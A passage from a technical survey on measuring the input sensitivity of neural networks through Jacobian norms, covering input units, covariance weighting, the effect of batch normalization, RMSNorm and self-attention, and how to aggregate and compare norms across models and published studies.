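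If the models classify the same images at different resolutions, it is better to put a resizing layer in front of each and differentiate with respect to one shared image. The resulting Jacobians leave out changes too fine for the shared image to represent.

### Relative sensitivity

Another option is to measure changes as fractions. The relative sensitivity is

R = ‖J‖ ‖x‖ / ‖f(x)‖

With the spectral norm, R is the largest percentage change in the output per 1% change in the input, for small changes. For the toy network at the input (1, 1, 1), the logits are (3, 1, 1), and R is 1.57 with the spectral norm and 1.73 with the Frobenius norm.

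R has no units. Multiplying all the inputs or all the logits by a constant leaves it unchanged, and so does copying pixels if the network averages the copies. For attacks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the length of a perturbation to a fixed fraction of the image's length, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio constant. Lowering the resolution of natural images barely changes their average squared pixel value, so this limit grows as √d.

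However, R depends on where the input scale has its zero. A network appears about 15 times as sensitive when it receives a temperature as 293 kelvins instead of 20 °C, although its predictions are the same. Judging by the means and standard deviations that Hoffman and colleagues list, measuring pixel values from black instead of from their mean multiplies the length of a typical image vector by 1.09 for MNIST and by 2.2 for ImageNet. The choice of zero could thus double the apparent sensitivity of an ImageNet model relative to an MNIST model.

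Adding a constant to every logit changes the denominator of R, so the logits need centering first. But centered logits are close to zero when the network gives all classes similar probabilities, which makes R very large. For a single output that passes through zero with a nonzero slope, the average of R over inputs is typically infinite. A sample average therefore keeps jumping as one adds inputs, and a median is more stable.

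Both problems disappear if we replace the two lengths with typical distances from the mean, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. These distances are the same for every input, so no single uncertain prediction can dominate the average.

### Weighting directions by the data's covariance

Distances from the mean still treat all input directions alike. Novak and colleagues derived the Frobenius norm from noise with equal variance in every coordinate, but inputs don't vary equally in every direction. If the noise has covariance matrix Σ instead, the products Δx_j Δx_k average to Σ_jk, and the same derivation gives

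E‖JΔx‖² = tr(JΣJᵀ)

When Σ is the covariance of the data, this measure does not depend on the units or zero point of any input, even if the inputs have different scales. Dividing it by the total variance of the outputs over the dataset also removes the dependence on output units. The result is 1 for any linear function. For the earlier example f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), with inputs of variance 1, it averages about 51, because the ripple makes the function much steeper while adding little to its variance.

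For ImageNet, Σ would take about 90 gigabytes to store, but there is no need to compute it. If a and b are two random images from the dataset, v = (a − b)/√2 has covariance Σ, so one can compute Jv with a JVP and average ‖Jv‖² over many pairs. Alternatively, one can compute a VJP for a random output vector and average its squared dot product with many samples of v, which takes only one backward pass per output vector.

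This weighting can reverse which of two networks measures as more sensitive. For example, suppose two neighboring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Network A has gradient (1, 1), so it responds to their shared brightness, while network B has gradient (1.5, −1.5) and responds to the contrast between them. The ordinary norms are 1.41 for A and 2.12 for B. The weighted norms are 1.95 for A and 0.67 for B. B's weighted norm is smaller because the two pixels rarely differ much.

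The weighted norm is better for measuring sensitivity to changes that resemble differences between real images, but it is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. In the experiments with copied pixels, the copies are always equal in the data, so the weighted norm gives no weight to changes that make them differ. Those changes are probably what made the larger images more vulnerable.

Walker and colleagues also used covariance, but to build a model rather than measure one. They studied a kernel method that learns how much weight to give each direction when comparing examples, and set its initial weights from the data's covariance instead of weighting all directions equally. Across a set of tabular tasks, the covariance-based weights lowered the success rate of attacks from 71.6% to 68.3%, but also lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 83.2%. This is modest evidence that ignoring directions in which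 the data hardly vary can improve robustness.

### Leaving out the direction of the input

Walker and colleagues can exclude the direction of x from input-side random projections by replacing each random vector v with v⊥ = v − (x·v)x/‖x‖². The average of ‖Jv⊥‖² is then ‖J‖_F² − ‖Jx‖²/‖x‖², the squared norm minus the part along x. This is also the squared distance from J to the nearest matrix whose rows are all multiples of x.

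The direction of x matters because a ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = Jx. Sensitivity to directions perpendicular to x therefore contributes nothing to the output at x, and the loss at that point does not penalize it. For such a network, the estimator is closely related to relative sensitivity. With the Frobenius norm, R² − 1 equals the squared norm of J perpendicular to x divided by its squared norm along x. In the toy network at (1, 1, 1), these squared norms are 7.33 and 3.67, so R² = 3.

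As a training penalty on MNIST, the version without x did no better. The plain Frobenius penalty with one output-side projection was the most effective at aligning the Jacobian with the input and making the network robust. These results are only weak evidence about which is the better measure of a trained network.

The measures respond differently to changes in how the inputs are represented, assuming that the network is adjusted to produce the same outputs:

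| Change to the inputs | Frobenius norm | Relative sensitivity | Covariance-weighted norm | Norm without the direction of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by 10 | Falls tenfold | Same | Same | Falls tenfold |
| Multiply each by a different constant | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Add a constant to all | Same | Changes | Same | Usually changes |
| Copy pixels k times, average the copies | Falls by √k | Same | Same | Falls by √k |
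| Copy pixels k times, use one copy | Same | Rises by √k | Same | Usually rises |

### Units for text

A language model's Jacobian is taken with respect to a sequence of embeddings, whose scale is arbitrary. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights that multiply them leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the Jacobian's norm. RMSNorm cancels the scale of its input, so it can do part of this compensation without any change to the weights. Some transformers also multiply the embeddings by the square root of their width before the first layer. With embeddings of 6,144 numbers, as in the largest K2-Horizon model, differentiating before that step rather than after it would make the norm 78 times larger.

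A more meaningful unit is the typical difference between two tokens. For each position, one can draw two tokens at random from ordinary text and use the difference between their embeddings, divided by √2, as that position's part of v. This is covariance weighting again, and the scale of the embeddings cancels. The result is still a linear approximation, so it doesn't predict the effect of replacing a token.

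The norm also depends on the length of the text, because the squared Frobenius norm is a sum over input positions. If a text grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens and every token keeps the same influence on the logits at the last position, the norm doubles. If the model averages over all tokens, each token's influence falls fourfold and the norm halves. If only the last few tokens matter, the norm stays the same. Models should therefore be compared on texts of equal length, but the same text may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. Dividing the squared norm by the number of positions gives the average effect of changing one token, but a token covers less text in the second model. Replacing whole words, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

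The choice of output position matters as much. Using the logits at all positions counts each token's effect on every later prediction. If all these effects are equally strong, the norm grows fourfold between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, instead of doubling as it would with a single output position. Walker and colleagues used only the last position when they studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, which makes sense for a task with a single answer. In ordinary text, the last position is an arbitrary cutoff, and the next token may be almost certain in the middle of a familiar phrase but very uncertain at the start of a sentence. It is better to measure at many positions, one at a time, and to cut the text at the same characters for every model.

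## How normalization layers change the measure

Normalization layers rescale a network's activations, much as preprocessing rescales its inputs. But the value they divide by can depend on the input being measured or on other inputs in the same batch, and either dependence changes the Jacobian.

### Batch normalization has two modes

Batch normalization handles each feature (a unit, or a channel in a convolutional network) separately. It turns the feature's value h into

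y = γ(h − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In evaluation mode, batch normalization uses constants μ and σ² saved during training. Each feature then has a fixed slope of γ/√(σ² + ε), and merging the layer into the linear layer before it leaves the network's output unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian as the largest |γ|/√(σ² + ε) over all features. They expect this to be around 1 because γ is usually close to σ, but training can move γ away from σ. For example, a feature with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a slope of about 10.

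In training mode, μ and σ² come from the current batch, so a change to one example moves the outputs of all the others. Let ĥ_i be the normalized value for example i in a batch of B. With γ = 1 and ε negligible,

∂ĥ_i/∂h_j = (1/σ)(δ_ij − 1/B − ĥ_i ĥ_j/B)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier formula for standardizing an image by its own mean and standard deviation, with examples in place of pixels.

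A per-example Jacobian keeps only the derivatives of each example's output with respect to its own input (the terms with i = j). For a single batch normalization layer, it leaves out a share (1 + ĥ_i²)/B of the squared response. With ĥ_i² = 1, that share is 1.6% for a batch of 128 and 50% for a batch of four. In a batch of two, the normalized values are always 1 and −1, so the derivatives are all zero.

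Galloway and colleagues point out that if two batches differ in a single example, batch normalization gives every example a different representation in each batch, and that stacking these layers amplifies the difference.

### How the batched estimator fails

The batched version of the random-projection estimator differentiates the sum of u_i·f(x_i) over the batch. Let J_ij be the Jacobian of example i's outputs with respect to example j's input. The gradient with respect to x_j is then Σ_i J_ijᵀu_i. If the examples don't interact, only J_jjᵀu_j remains, which is the VJP we want. In training mode, batch normalization makes the examples interact, so the other terms remain too.

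If each example has its own random vector, the squared length of this gradient averages Σ_i ‖J_ij‖_F². This measures the effect of x_j on the outputs of the whole batch rather than the sensitivity of f at x_j. If all examples share one vector, as in the code that Varga and colleagues printed, the average is ‖Σ_i J_ij‖_F², so effects on different examples can cancel.

For example, suppose a network's only output is one normalized feature, and the feature's values in a batch of four are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and the saved statistics are the same. In training mode, raising the first value moves the first output at a rate of 0.5 and the third at −0.5. The possible measurements for the first example are:

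| Measurement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Evaluation mode | 1 |
| Training mode, the example's own output only | 0.5 |
| Training mode, batched estimator, separate random signs (root mean square) | 0.71 |
| Training mode, batched estimator, shared random sign | 0 |

Batch-normalized values always sum to zero over the batch, so the shared-vector estimate is exactly zero for any network made of a linear layer, batch normalization and another linear layer. A ReLU after the normalization makes the cancellation incomplete.

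Computing the exact Jacobian in batches can fail in the same way. A common shortcut is to take each class in turn, sum its logit over the batch, and differentiate the sum. This is equivalent to using the same one-hot vector for every example.

The algorithm of Hoffman and colleagues differentiates one sum over the batch, with a separate vector for each example. They applied it to ResNet-18, which contains batch normalization. If those layers were in training mode, as they usually are during training, the penalty included each image's effect on the logits of the other images. This problem doesn't affect their comparison of exact and estimated penalties, which used a network without batch normalization.

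Layer normalization and RMSNorm compute their statistics from one example, and in transformers from one token, so they don't make an example's output depend on the rest of the batch. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) penalizes the Jacobian of a network that scores how realistic generated images look. The method draws separate random signs for each image, and the trainable part of the network uses RMSNorm, which normalizes each image independently.

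Batch normalization also affects perturbation tests. Adding 0.1 to all four values in the example leaves the outputs unchanged in training mode, because the mean also rises by 0.1, but it moves every output by 0.1 in evaluation mode. Adversarial images can shift the batch statistics in a similar way. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) describes a training method that addresses this by using separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images.

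### Exponential sensitivity to whole batches

*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalization as a map from one whole batch to another. It proves that the Lipschitz constant of this map can grow exponentially with depth, even if the activations are linear and the weight matrices are all orthogonal, so they don't stretch their inputs.

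The proof treats a batch as a matrix with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by the weights and rescales every column to length one. Neither step can increase the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, so a batch whose rank is too low stays that way through every layer. The main proof omits mean subtraction, but the result also holds with it.

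A second batch can be exponentially close to the first but have full rank. With suitable weights, the layers gradually enlarge its tiny independent component until the columns are well separated. The two nearly identical batches therefore produce outputs that are a substantial distance apart. The inputs in the proof are never close to zero, so the growth doesn't come from dividing by a tiny total length.

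This theorem applies only in training mode. In evaluation mode, the same linear network is a single affine map, so the theorem can't by itself explain why a deployed network is easy to fool.

Soleymani and colleagues also tested a prediction of their theory on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise that added new singular directions to an image lowered accuracy, confidence and margins much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions. However, real images may vary little in those new directions, so a network without normalization might also perform badly under such noise. The gap is evidence about batch normalization only if it is smaller in networks without batch normalization.

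### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a vector x with d entries by the root mean square of those entries, which is ‖x‖/√d. Leaving out ε and the learned weights, the output is √d x/‖x‖. The derivative of ‖x‖ with respect to x_j is x_j/‖x‖, so the quotient rule gives

∂(x_i/‖x‖)/∂x_j = δ_ij/‖x‖ − x_i x_j/‖x‖³

In matrix form, the Jacobian is

J = (√d/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The Jacobian of RMSNorm removes any change along the direction of the input x, since making x longer doesn't change the output. It scales changes perpendicular to x by √d/‖x‖, where d is the dimension of x.

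For example, x = (4, 2, 2, 1) has length 5, so √d/‖x‖ is 2/5. Multiplying x by ten gives:

| | x = (4, 2, 2, 1) | x = (40, 20, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Spectral norm of J | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Frobenius norm of J | 0.693 | 0.0693 |
| Output change per unit change in the first entry | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Output change per 1% change in the first entry | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |

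If a function's output does not depend on the scale of its input, then f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c, and differentiating both sides with respect to x gives cJ(cx) = J(x). Multiplying an input by ten therefore divides the Jacobian norm by ten but leaves the relative sensitivity unchanged.

Layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the entries before rescaling. Its Jacobian, which Emadi derives, is the matrix given earlier for standardizing an image, with each row multiplied by a learned weight γ. For (4, 2, 2, 1) with γ = 1, the standard deviation is 1.09, so the spectral norm is 1/1.09 = 0.92, more than twice the value for RMSNorm. The norm is larger because subtracting the mean shortens the vector, so the layer multiplies it by a larger factor. Jacobians measured just before these two kinds of layer can therefore differ through the mean alone.

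### Epsilon and worst-case bounds

RMSNorm divides its input x by r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε). Li and colleagues show that, before the learned weights are applied, the Jacobian scales directions perpendicular to x by 1/r and the direction along x by ε/r³. With ε = 10⁻⁶, ε/r³ is negligible for ordinary activations.

The constant ε matters when the root mean square of x is close to √ε, here 0.001. At exactly 0.001, the Jacobian's spectral norm is 707, and multiplying x by ten reduces it about sevenfold instead of tenfold. The norm reaches its maximum of 1/√ε, or 1,000, at x = 0. For the vector (4, 2, 2, 1), that maximum is 2,500 times the actual norm.

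A bound for a whole network is a product of many such factors. Li and colleagues derive one for the transformer part of their scoring network. For four transformer blocks at initialization, their formula gives more than 10²² if ε = 10⁻⁶ and the RMSNorm weights are 1. They note that RMSNorm reaches its worst case only near a token of all zeros. The bound shows that sensitivity is finite under their assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how large the sensitivity is.

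### Rescaling the weights before a normalization layer

Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies its outputs by ten, and a normalization layer right after it cancels the change. Apart from the effect of ε, the stabilizing constant in the normalization, the network computes the same function and has the same input-output Jacobian, but the product of its layers' weight norms rises tenfold.

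*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) notes that most weights in modern networks have this property. Weight decay can therefore greatly shrink the layer product without making the function less sensitive. It may still affect the function indirectly by changing the course of training.

*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) derives a related result for weight gradients. If a linear or ReLU network ends in RMSNorm, the size of each layer's gradient doesn't depend on the size of the other layers' weights. The input Jacobian behaves similarly, because scaling up a layer's weights makes the activations larger, which shrinks the Jacobian of RMSNorm by the same factor.

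In evaluation mode, batch normalization cancels a rescaling of the preceding weights only if its saved statistics change too. Suppose a weight matrix has norm 2 and the batch normalization after it has a saved standard deviation σ = 4 and scale γ = 1 for every feature, so the two layers together have norm 0.5. If training had produced weights ten times larger, σ would be 40 and the combined norm would still be 0.5. Multiplying only the weights by ten after training leaves σ at 4 and raises the combined norm to 5.

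Merging batch normalization into the weights before computing a layer product removes the arbitrary scale of the weights. This doesn't work for RMSNorm, because its worst-case factor of 1/√ε stays the same when the weights grow, so multiplying the weights by ten still raises the bound tenfold.

The output layer is usually an exception, because no normalization follows it. Its weights can still enlarge the logits, so normalized networks have all the problems with logit scale described earlier. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* tries adding a batch normalization layer that uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the logits in a batch. One could also match temperatures after training in a similar way, by centering each model's logits and dividing them by their standard deviation over the test set.

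### The residual stream in transformers

In a pre-norm transformer, each sublayer normalizes a copy of the hidden state h, processes it, and adds the result back:

h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(N(h_k))

Each sublayer adds F_k(N(h)) to the running sum h, called the residual stream, where N is the normalization and F_k is an attention or feed-forward block. The sublayer's Jacobian is therefore I + J_F J_N, and J_N is inversely proportional to the size of h. If J_F has a norm of 5, the term J_F J_N can multiply the size of a change by up to 5 when the root mean square of h is 1, but by at most 0.1 when the root mean square has grown to 50. The identity term passes the change on at full size in both cases.

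Emadi warns that the identity term doesn't guarantee that a change survives, because the other terms can cancel it. For example, if the hidden state is a single number and sublayers alternately add and subtract half of it, they multiply any change by 1.5 and 0.5 in turn. After 40 sublayers, 0.3% of the original change is left.

A post-norm transformer instead normalizes after the addition, so J_N multiplies the identity term as well. Emadi trained three 774-million-parameter models of each kind for 2,000 steps. The pre-norm models reached an average loss of 4.51, while two of the three post-norm models stalled near 7.67, having hardly learned. Comparing Jacobian norms between the two groups would therefore partly reflect how much the models had learned.

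Pre-norm language models usually normalize the residual stream before computing the logits, so the logits are W_U N(h), where h is the final residual stream, N is the normalization and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Doubling the embeddings and the output of every sublayer then leaves the logits unchanged. This doubling halves the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the embeddings, but it doesn't change the Jacobian of h, because both h and the embeddings have doubled. Sensitivity measured just before the final normalization can therefore rank two models differently from sensitivity measured at the logits.

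The shortcut J = W_U J_h, which reduces the number of backward passes for language models, works only if J_h is the Jacobian of the state after the final normalization. If J_h is computed for the state before normalization, the product omits the factor of √d/‖h‖. If h has a root mean square of 50 and the normalization's learned weights are close to 1, the resulting norm is about 50 times too large. The norm also includes changes along h, which have no effect on the logits.

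### Self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token i's output is then a weighted average of all the tokens, Σ_j p_j x_j, with weights p = softmax(a x_i x_j) over j and a fixed constant a. If x_i = 0, all the dot products are zero and every one of the N tokens gets a weight of 1/N. Differentiating the output with respect to x_i at that point gives

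a Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. This has no upper limit, because the tokens can be as spread out as one likes.

With a = 1 and tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative is 2s²/3 + 1/3. It is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10, and 6,667 for s = 100. Moving the first token slightly above zero shifts most of the weight to s, so the first token's output rises from 0 to nearly s.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded range makes the Lipschitz constant of dot-product attention finite, but its value then depends on the range. Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that uses distances instead of dot products and the same weight matrix for queries and keys. Its constant is finite for inputs of any size, and their bound on it grows roughly as √N log N, where N is the number of tokens.

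In a pre-norm transformer, normalization limits the size of attention's inputs, and Emadi derives a finite bound for attention on such inputs. But the normalization layer is itself steep near zero, where only ε keeps its slope finite. Normalization also reverses the effect of scale. In the three-token example, multiplying large inputs by ten makes the derivative about a hundred times larger. With RMSNorm in front of attention, multiplying all the inputs by ten makes the Jacobian ten times smaller.

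Vision transformers, such as those that Khromov and Singh measured, may have no finite Lipschitz constant unless one states a range of pixel values.

### Does batch normalization make networks more sensitive?

Galloway and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization, and also tested pretrained ImageNet models. Some of their accuracies, without and then with batch normalization, were:

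| Network | Clean images | Random noise | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 on SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG8 on CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet (top 5) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

Batch normalization raised accuracy on clean images but lowered it under attack in all three cases. Its effect under random noise was mixed. All four pretrained VGG models with batch normalization did worse under attack, by 8.5 to 11 percentage points, but two of them did clearly better under noise.

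These results are accuracies, not gradient norms. Logit scale doesn't affect accuracy under random noise, but it could affect the attacks, which follow the gradient of the loss, if saturation made that gradient round to zero. The comparisons don't match logit scales, so they don't show whether normalized networks have larger Jacobian norms.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, also report that batch normalization raises accuracy but reduces robustness. They attribute this to greater reliance on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the image can disrupt. If so, the normalized network has learned a different function, and merging or removing its normalization layers after training would not make it robust.

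They also find that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later. Batch normalization usually speeds up training, so after the same number of epochs the normalized network may simply be further along. Comparing networks at equal training loss as well as at equal epochs would help separate the two explanations.

Forouzesh and colleagues found that batch normalization sharply lowered S, their measure of how much the logits respond to random noise. This seems to contradict both papers, but Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that S depends on logit scale.

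Much of the drop in S with batch normalization could come from smaller logits, because the initial weights in their regularization experiments were far larger than usual. They drew these weights from a standard normal distribution, so by their formula each hidden layer of 500 units multiplies S by 250 in an untrained network. Batch normalization after each hidden layer's weights cancels this growth everywhere except in the last hidden layer.

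A fairer test would run both networks in evaluation mode on images they both classify correctly, compare the margin divided by the length of its gradient, and check the result with an adversarial attack.

### Rules for measuring normalized networks

Trained networks should be in evaluation mode, both because that is how people use them and because it turns off dropout, which would add its own randomness. To check whether examples in a batch affect each other, one can compute the norm for the same image in two different batches, using the same random vectors. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the examples are interacting and all batched estimates are unreliable.

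When computing a Jacobian penalty during training, one can either hold the batch statistics fixed, which makes each example's vector-Jacobian product (VJP) separate again, or penalize each example's effect on the whole batch. In the second case, each example needs its own random vector, because the effects can cancel if the examples share one.

For networks with layer normalization or RMSNorm, it helps to double the input and see whether the logits change. If they stay nearly the same, the raw Jacobian norm mostly reflects input scale, and relative sensitivity is the better measure. For a language model, this test means doubling the embeddings at the point of differentiation. A few inputs with activations near √ε can also dominate an average, so it helps to check the largest individual norms before averaging.

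## From values at single inputs to a comparison of models

The estimators in the earlier sections give a norm at one input, but a comparison of models usually rests on one number per model. The common ways to combine the norms are the mean, the root mean square (RMS), the median and the maximum. Suppose three models have these norms on the same five images:

| Model | Norms | Mean | RMS | Median | Maximum |
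|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 14 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 2 | 14 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 6 |

A is more sensitive than B by the mean but less sensitive by the median. A is less sensitive than C by the mean but more sensitive by the RMS. A single image causes both reversals.

The RMS of the Frobenius norm gives the expected squared response to small noise on a randomly chosen image. The median describes a typical image, and the maximum describes the most sensitive image in the sample. The mean has no equally direct interpretation, but one extreme image affects it less than it affects the RMS.

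Real distributions can be this skewed. Khromov and Singh plotted the norms for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and found a long right tail, so these networks are fairly smooth near most images and much steeper near a few. For fully connected networks, the power laws they fitted imply that doubling the depth raises the maximum norm about fourfold but the mean only 2.3-fold.

Language models also have outliers. Jaca and colleagues report that a few tokens inflate the mean in the second and third layers of their model, and plot the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each layer. Percentiles require no extra computation once the individual norms are known, and they show whether a difference in means comes from most inputs or only a few.

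### Maxima and medians of noisy estimates

A random projection gives an unbiased estimate of the squared norm at each input. However, the largest of many such estimates is too high on average, because it tends to come from an input where the error was large and positive.

Suppose the Jacobian has rank one and the same norm at every input. With one Gaussian projection per input, each estimated norm is the true norm times |g|, where g is a standard normal. The largest of 100 estimates is then typically 2.7 times the true norm, and the largest of 10,000 is about four times the true norm. If the Jacobians instead have ten equal nonzero singular values, the largest of 10,000 estimates is only about 1.9 times the true norm. So over 10,000 inputs, a network with rank-one Jacobians and a norm of 10 everywhere would have an estimated maximum of about 40, while a network with ten equal singular values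 and a norm of 15 everywhere would have an estimated maximum of about 29.

A better procedure is to use the noisy estimates to select the few percent of inputs with the highest values, then compute the Jacobian norms at those inputs exactly. This can still miss the true maximum, but it won't overstate it. Power iteration won't overstate the maximum either, because it never overestimates the spectral norm.

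Medians are also biased. In the same rank-one example, the median of the one-projection estimates is only 67% of the true norm.

The maximum depends on the sample size even when each norm is exact. Khromov and Singh computed the norms of a ResNet18 for all of ImageNet's training images and then drew random subsets. The maximum over the full set was about 279. The average subset maximum was 21% lower with 50,000 images and 11% lower with 200,000, and the standard deviation between subsets was more than 20 at both sizes.

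### How to divide a budget of projections

For the mean squared norm, let V_in be the variance of the true squared norm between inputs, and V_proj the average variance of a single projection. Take N random inputs with k independent projections each. The estimate has two sources of error:

- The N inputs may be more or less sensitive than the average input. Averaging over them leaves a variance of V_in/N.
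- Each projection adds its own error. There are Nk independent errors, so their average has a variance of V_proj/(Nk).

The projection errors average to zero at every input, so they are uncorrelated with the first source of error and the variances add:

Var = V_in/N + V_proj/(Nk)

If the total number of projections P = Nk is fixed, this becomes

Var = (k V_in + V_proj)/P

The variance is smallest at k = 1, however noisy the projections are, because a projection at a new input reduces both kinds of error, while a second projection at the same input reduces only the projection error.

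For example, suppose the Jacobians have rank one, the projection vectors are Gaussian, and the mean squared norm and V_in are both 1. V_proj is then twice the mean fourth power of the norm, or 4. With 1,000 projections in total, the standard error is 7% for one projection on each of 1,000 inputs, 12% for ten on each of 100, and 32% for 100 on each of ten.

One projection per input stops being best in several situations:

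- **The inputs run out.** If there are only 500 suitable texts, the remaining budget has to go to more projections per text. If those 500 are the only texts of interest, the first term vanishes once all of them are in use.
- **A new input is expensive.** Each one needs a forward pass, which further projections can reuse. If a new input costs c₀ and each projection costs c₁, the best k is about √(c₀V_proj/(c₁V_in)). In the example, with equal costs, that is 2. The gain is small, since the variance is only 10% lower than with k = 1.
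- **The goal is a different summary.** A median, a maximum or a mean of unsquared norms needs accurate values at individual inputs, for the reasons above and because of the square-root bias.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. A thousand positions from ten texts may contain little more information than ten positions, so adding texts is more useful than adding positions from the same texts.

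With one projection per input, the standard deviation of the N estimates divided by √N is a valid standard error, because the spread includes noise from both the choice of inputs and the random projections. But it can be far too small if the sample misses rare extremes. If one input in 1,000 has a squared norm 10,000 times that of the others, these inputs raise the true mean about elevenfold. A sample of 500 inputs has a 61% chance of including none of them, in which case the estimate is much too low and its standard error doesn't reflect the error.

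### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Images that are difficult for one model are often difficult for another, so it is better to compute the difference between the two models' squared norms at each image and average the differences. If the squared norms have the same variance in both models and a correlation of 0.9 across images, using shared images reduces the variance of the average difference tenfold compared with separate samples of the same size. The standard error should then come from the spread of the per-image differences.

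Shared random vectors help in a similar way. If two classifiers have the same classes in the same order, one can use the same u for both models at a given image, and a fresh u for the next image. For Gaussian vectors, the covariance between the two estimates is

2 tr(J_A J_Aᵀ J_B J_Bᵀ)

This is never negative, so sharing a vector cannot increase the variance of the difference. For example, the squared norms of the toy Jacobian diag(3, 1, 1) and a second model's Jacobian, diag(2, 1, 1), differ by 5. The variance of the estimated difference is 202 with separate vectors and 50 with a shared one.

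For random signs, the covariance depends only on the off-diagonal entries of the two matrices. Sharing output vectors between the models usually helps, but it may not, because this covariance can be negative. Language models with different vocabularies cannot share output vectors.

Novak and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, such as true or random labels, and plotted the Jacobian norm of one network against that of the other. The side of the diagonal a point falls on shows which network is more sensitive, whatever width, depth or learning rate the two share.

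### Error bars for training runs

More inputs make the comparison of two trained networks more precise, but they don't show whether retraining both networks would reproduce the difference. Suppose one network has a mean norm of 10 and another 12, each with a sampling error of 0.1. These two networks clearly differ. But if the mean norm has a standard deviation of 2 between runs of the same training recipe, two such runs typically differ by about 2 as well. Eight runs of each recipe would reduce the standard error of the difference between the recipes' means to 1.

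Novak and colleagues usually trained each configuration with eight random seeds, and their error bars span one standard error on each side. Khromov and Singh mostly used four seeds, and their bars show one standard deviation. Even if the runs varied equally in both studies, the second set of bars would be 2.8 times as long, so readers cannot compare the two by eye.

The variation measured across runs also depends on what the seeds change. Gamba and colleagues used three seeds for plain convolutional networks and five for ResNets. The seeds varied the initial weights and the order of the training images, but not which labels were corrupted, so the runs do not capture variation from that choice.

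A released language model normally has only one training run. Comparing two such models can show which is more sensitive, but not whether the difference is due to the architecture or the training method.

### What published studies chose

The table includes two recent studies of language models. Jaca and colleagues study individual layers, and *Beyond Confidence*, by Liu and colleagues, measures how next-token probabilities respond to changes in the final hidden state.

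| Study | Output | Norm | Estimator | Input scaling | Aggregation | Normalization layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | Probabilities | Frobenius | Apparently the full Jacobian | Each image has mean 0 and variance 1 | Mean over test images | None |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | Average of the logits | Variance of the response (S) | Noise of 0.1 per pixel value | Not given for the main runs | Variance over test images and noise, then mean of log S over runs | Batch normalization in VGG and ResNet |
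| Gamba and colleagues | Logits | Spectral | Full Jacobian, then power iteration | Not given with the setup | RMS over training images | None in the convolutional networks |
| Khromov and Singh | Logits | Spectral | Full Jacobian, then power iteration | ImageNet: standardized by color channel | Maximum over training images, also the mean | Batch normalization in the ResNets |
| Jaca and colleagues, feed-forward layers | Layer output for one token | Spectral, and squared Frobenius divided by width | Exact | Hidden state entering the layer | Percentiles over tokens | Measured separately |
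| Jaca and colleagues, attention layers | Layer output for all tokens | Spectral | 50 rounds of power iteration | Hidden states entering the layer | One value per layer | Measured separately |
| Liu and colleagues | Probabilities | Frobenius | Exact formula | Final hidden state | One value per prompt | None after the final hidden state |

No two rows of the table give directly comparable values. The values from Gamba and colleagues and from Khromov and Singh come closest.

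Gamba and colleagues trained four-stage convolutional networks and ResNet18s of 64 different widths on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the training labels randomized. The plain networks ranged from 510 parameters to 1.6 million. The researchers left out batch normalization and weight decay and kept the learning rate fixed after a short warmup, so that width would be the main difference between the networks. They then took the RMS of the spectral norms over all training images. (Their appendix describes a plain mean instead, which would be lower for a skewed distribution.)

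Both the norm and the test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, the width at which a network first fits all its training data. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the threshold was at a width of 14 for the plain networks and 5 for the ResNets. The norm also peaked there when measured on test images and on random noise. Near the threshold, the norm kept growing throughout training, while in much wider networks it soon leveled off. The height of the norm's peak therefore depends on when training stops.

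Khromov and Singh found the same pattern with the mean and the maximum. In one set of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum norm was 148 at width 5, 756 at width 10 and 106 at width 40. They also moved the training images in directions that increase the loss and measured again. This changed each maximum by 6% or less and did not change the order of the six widths they tested.

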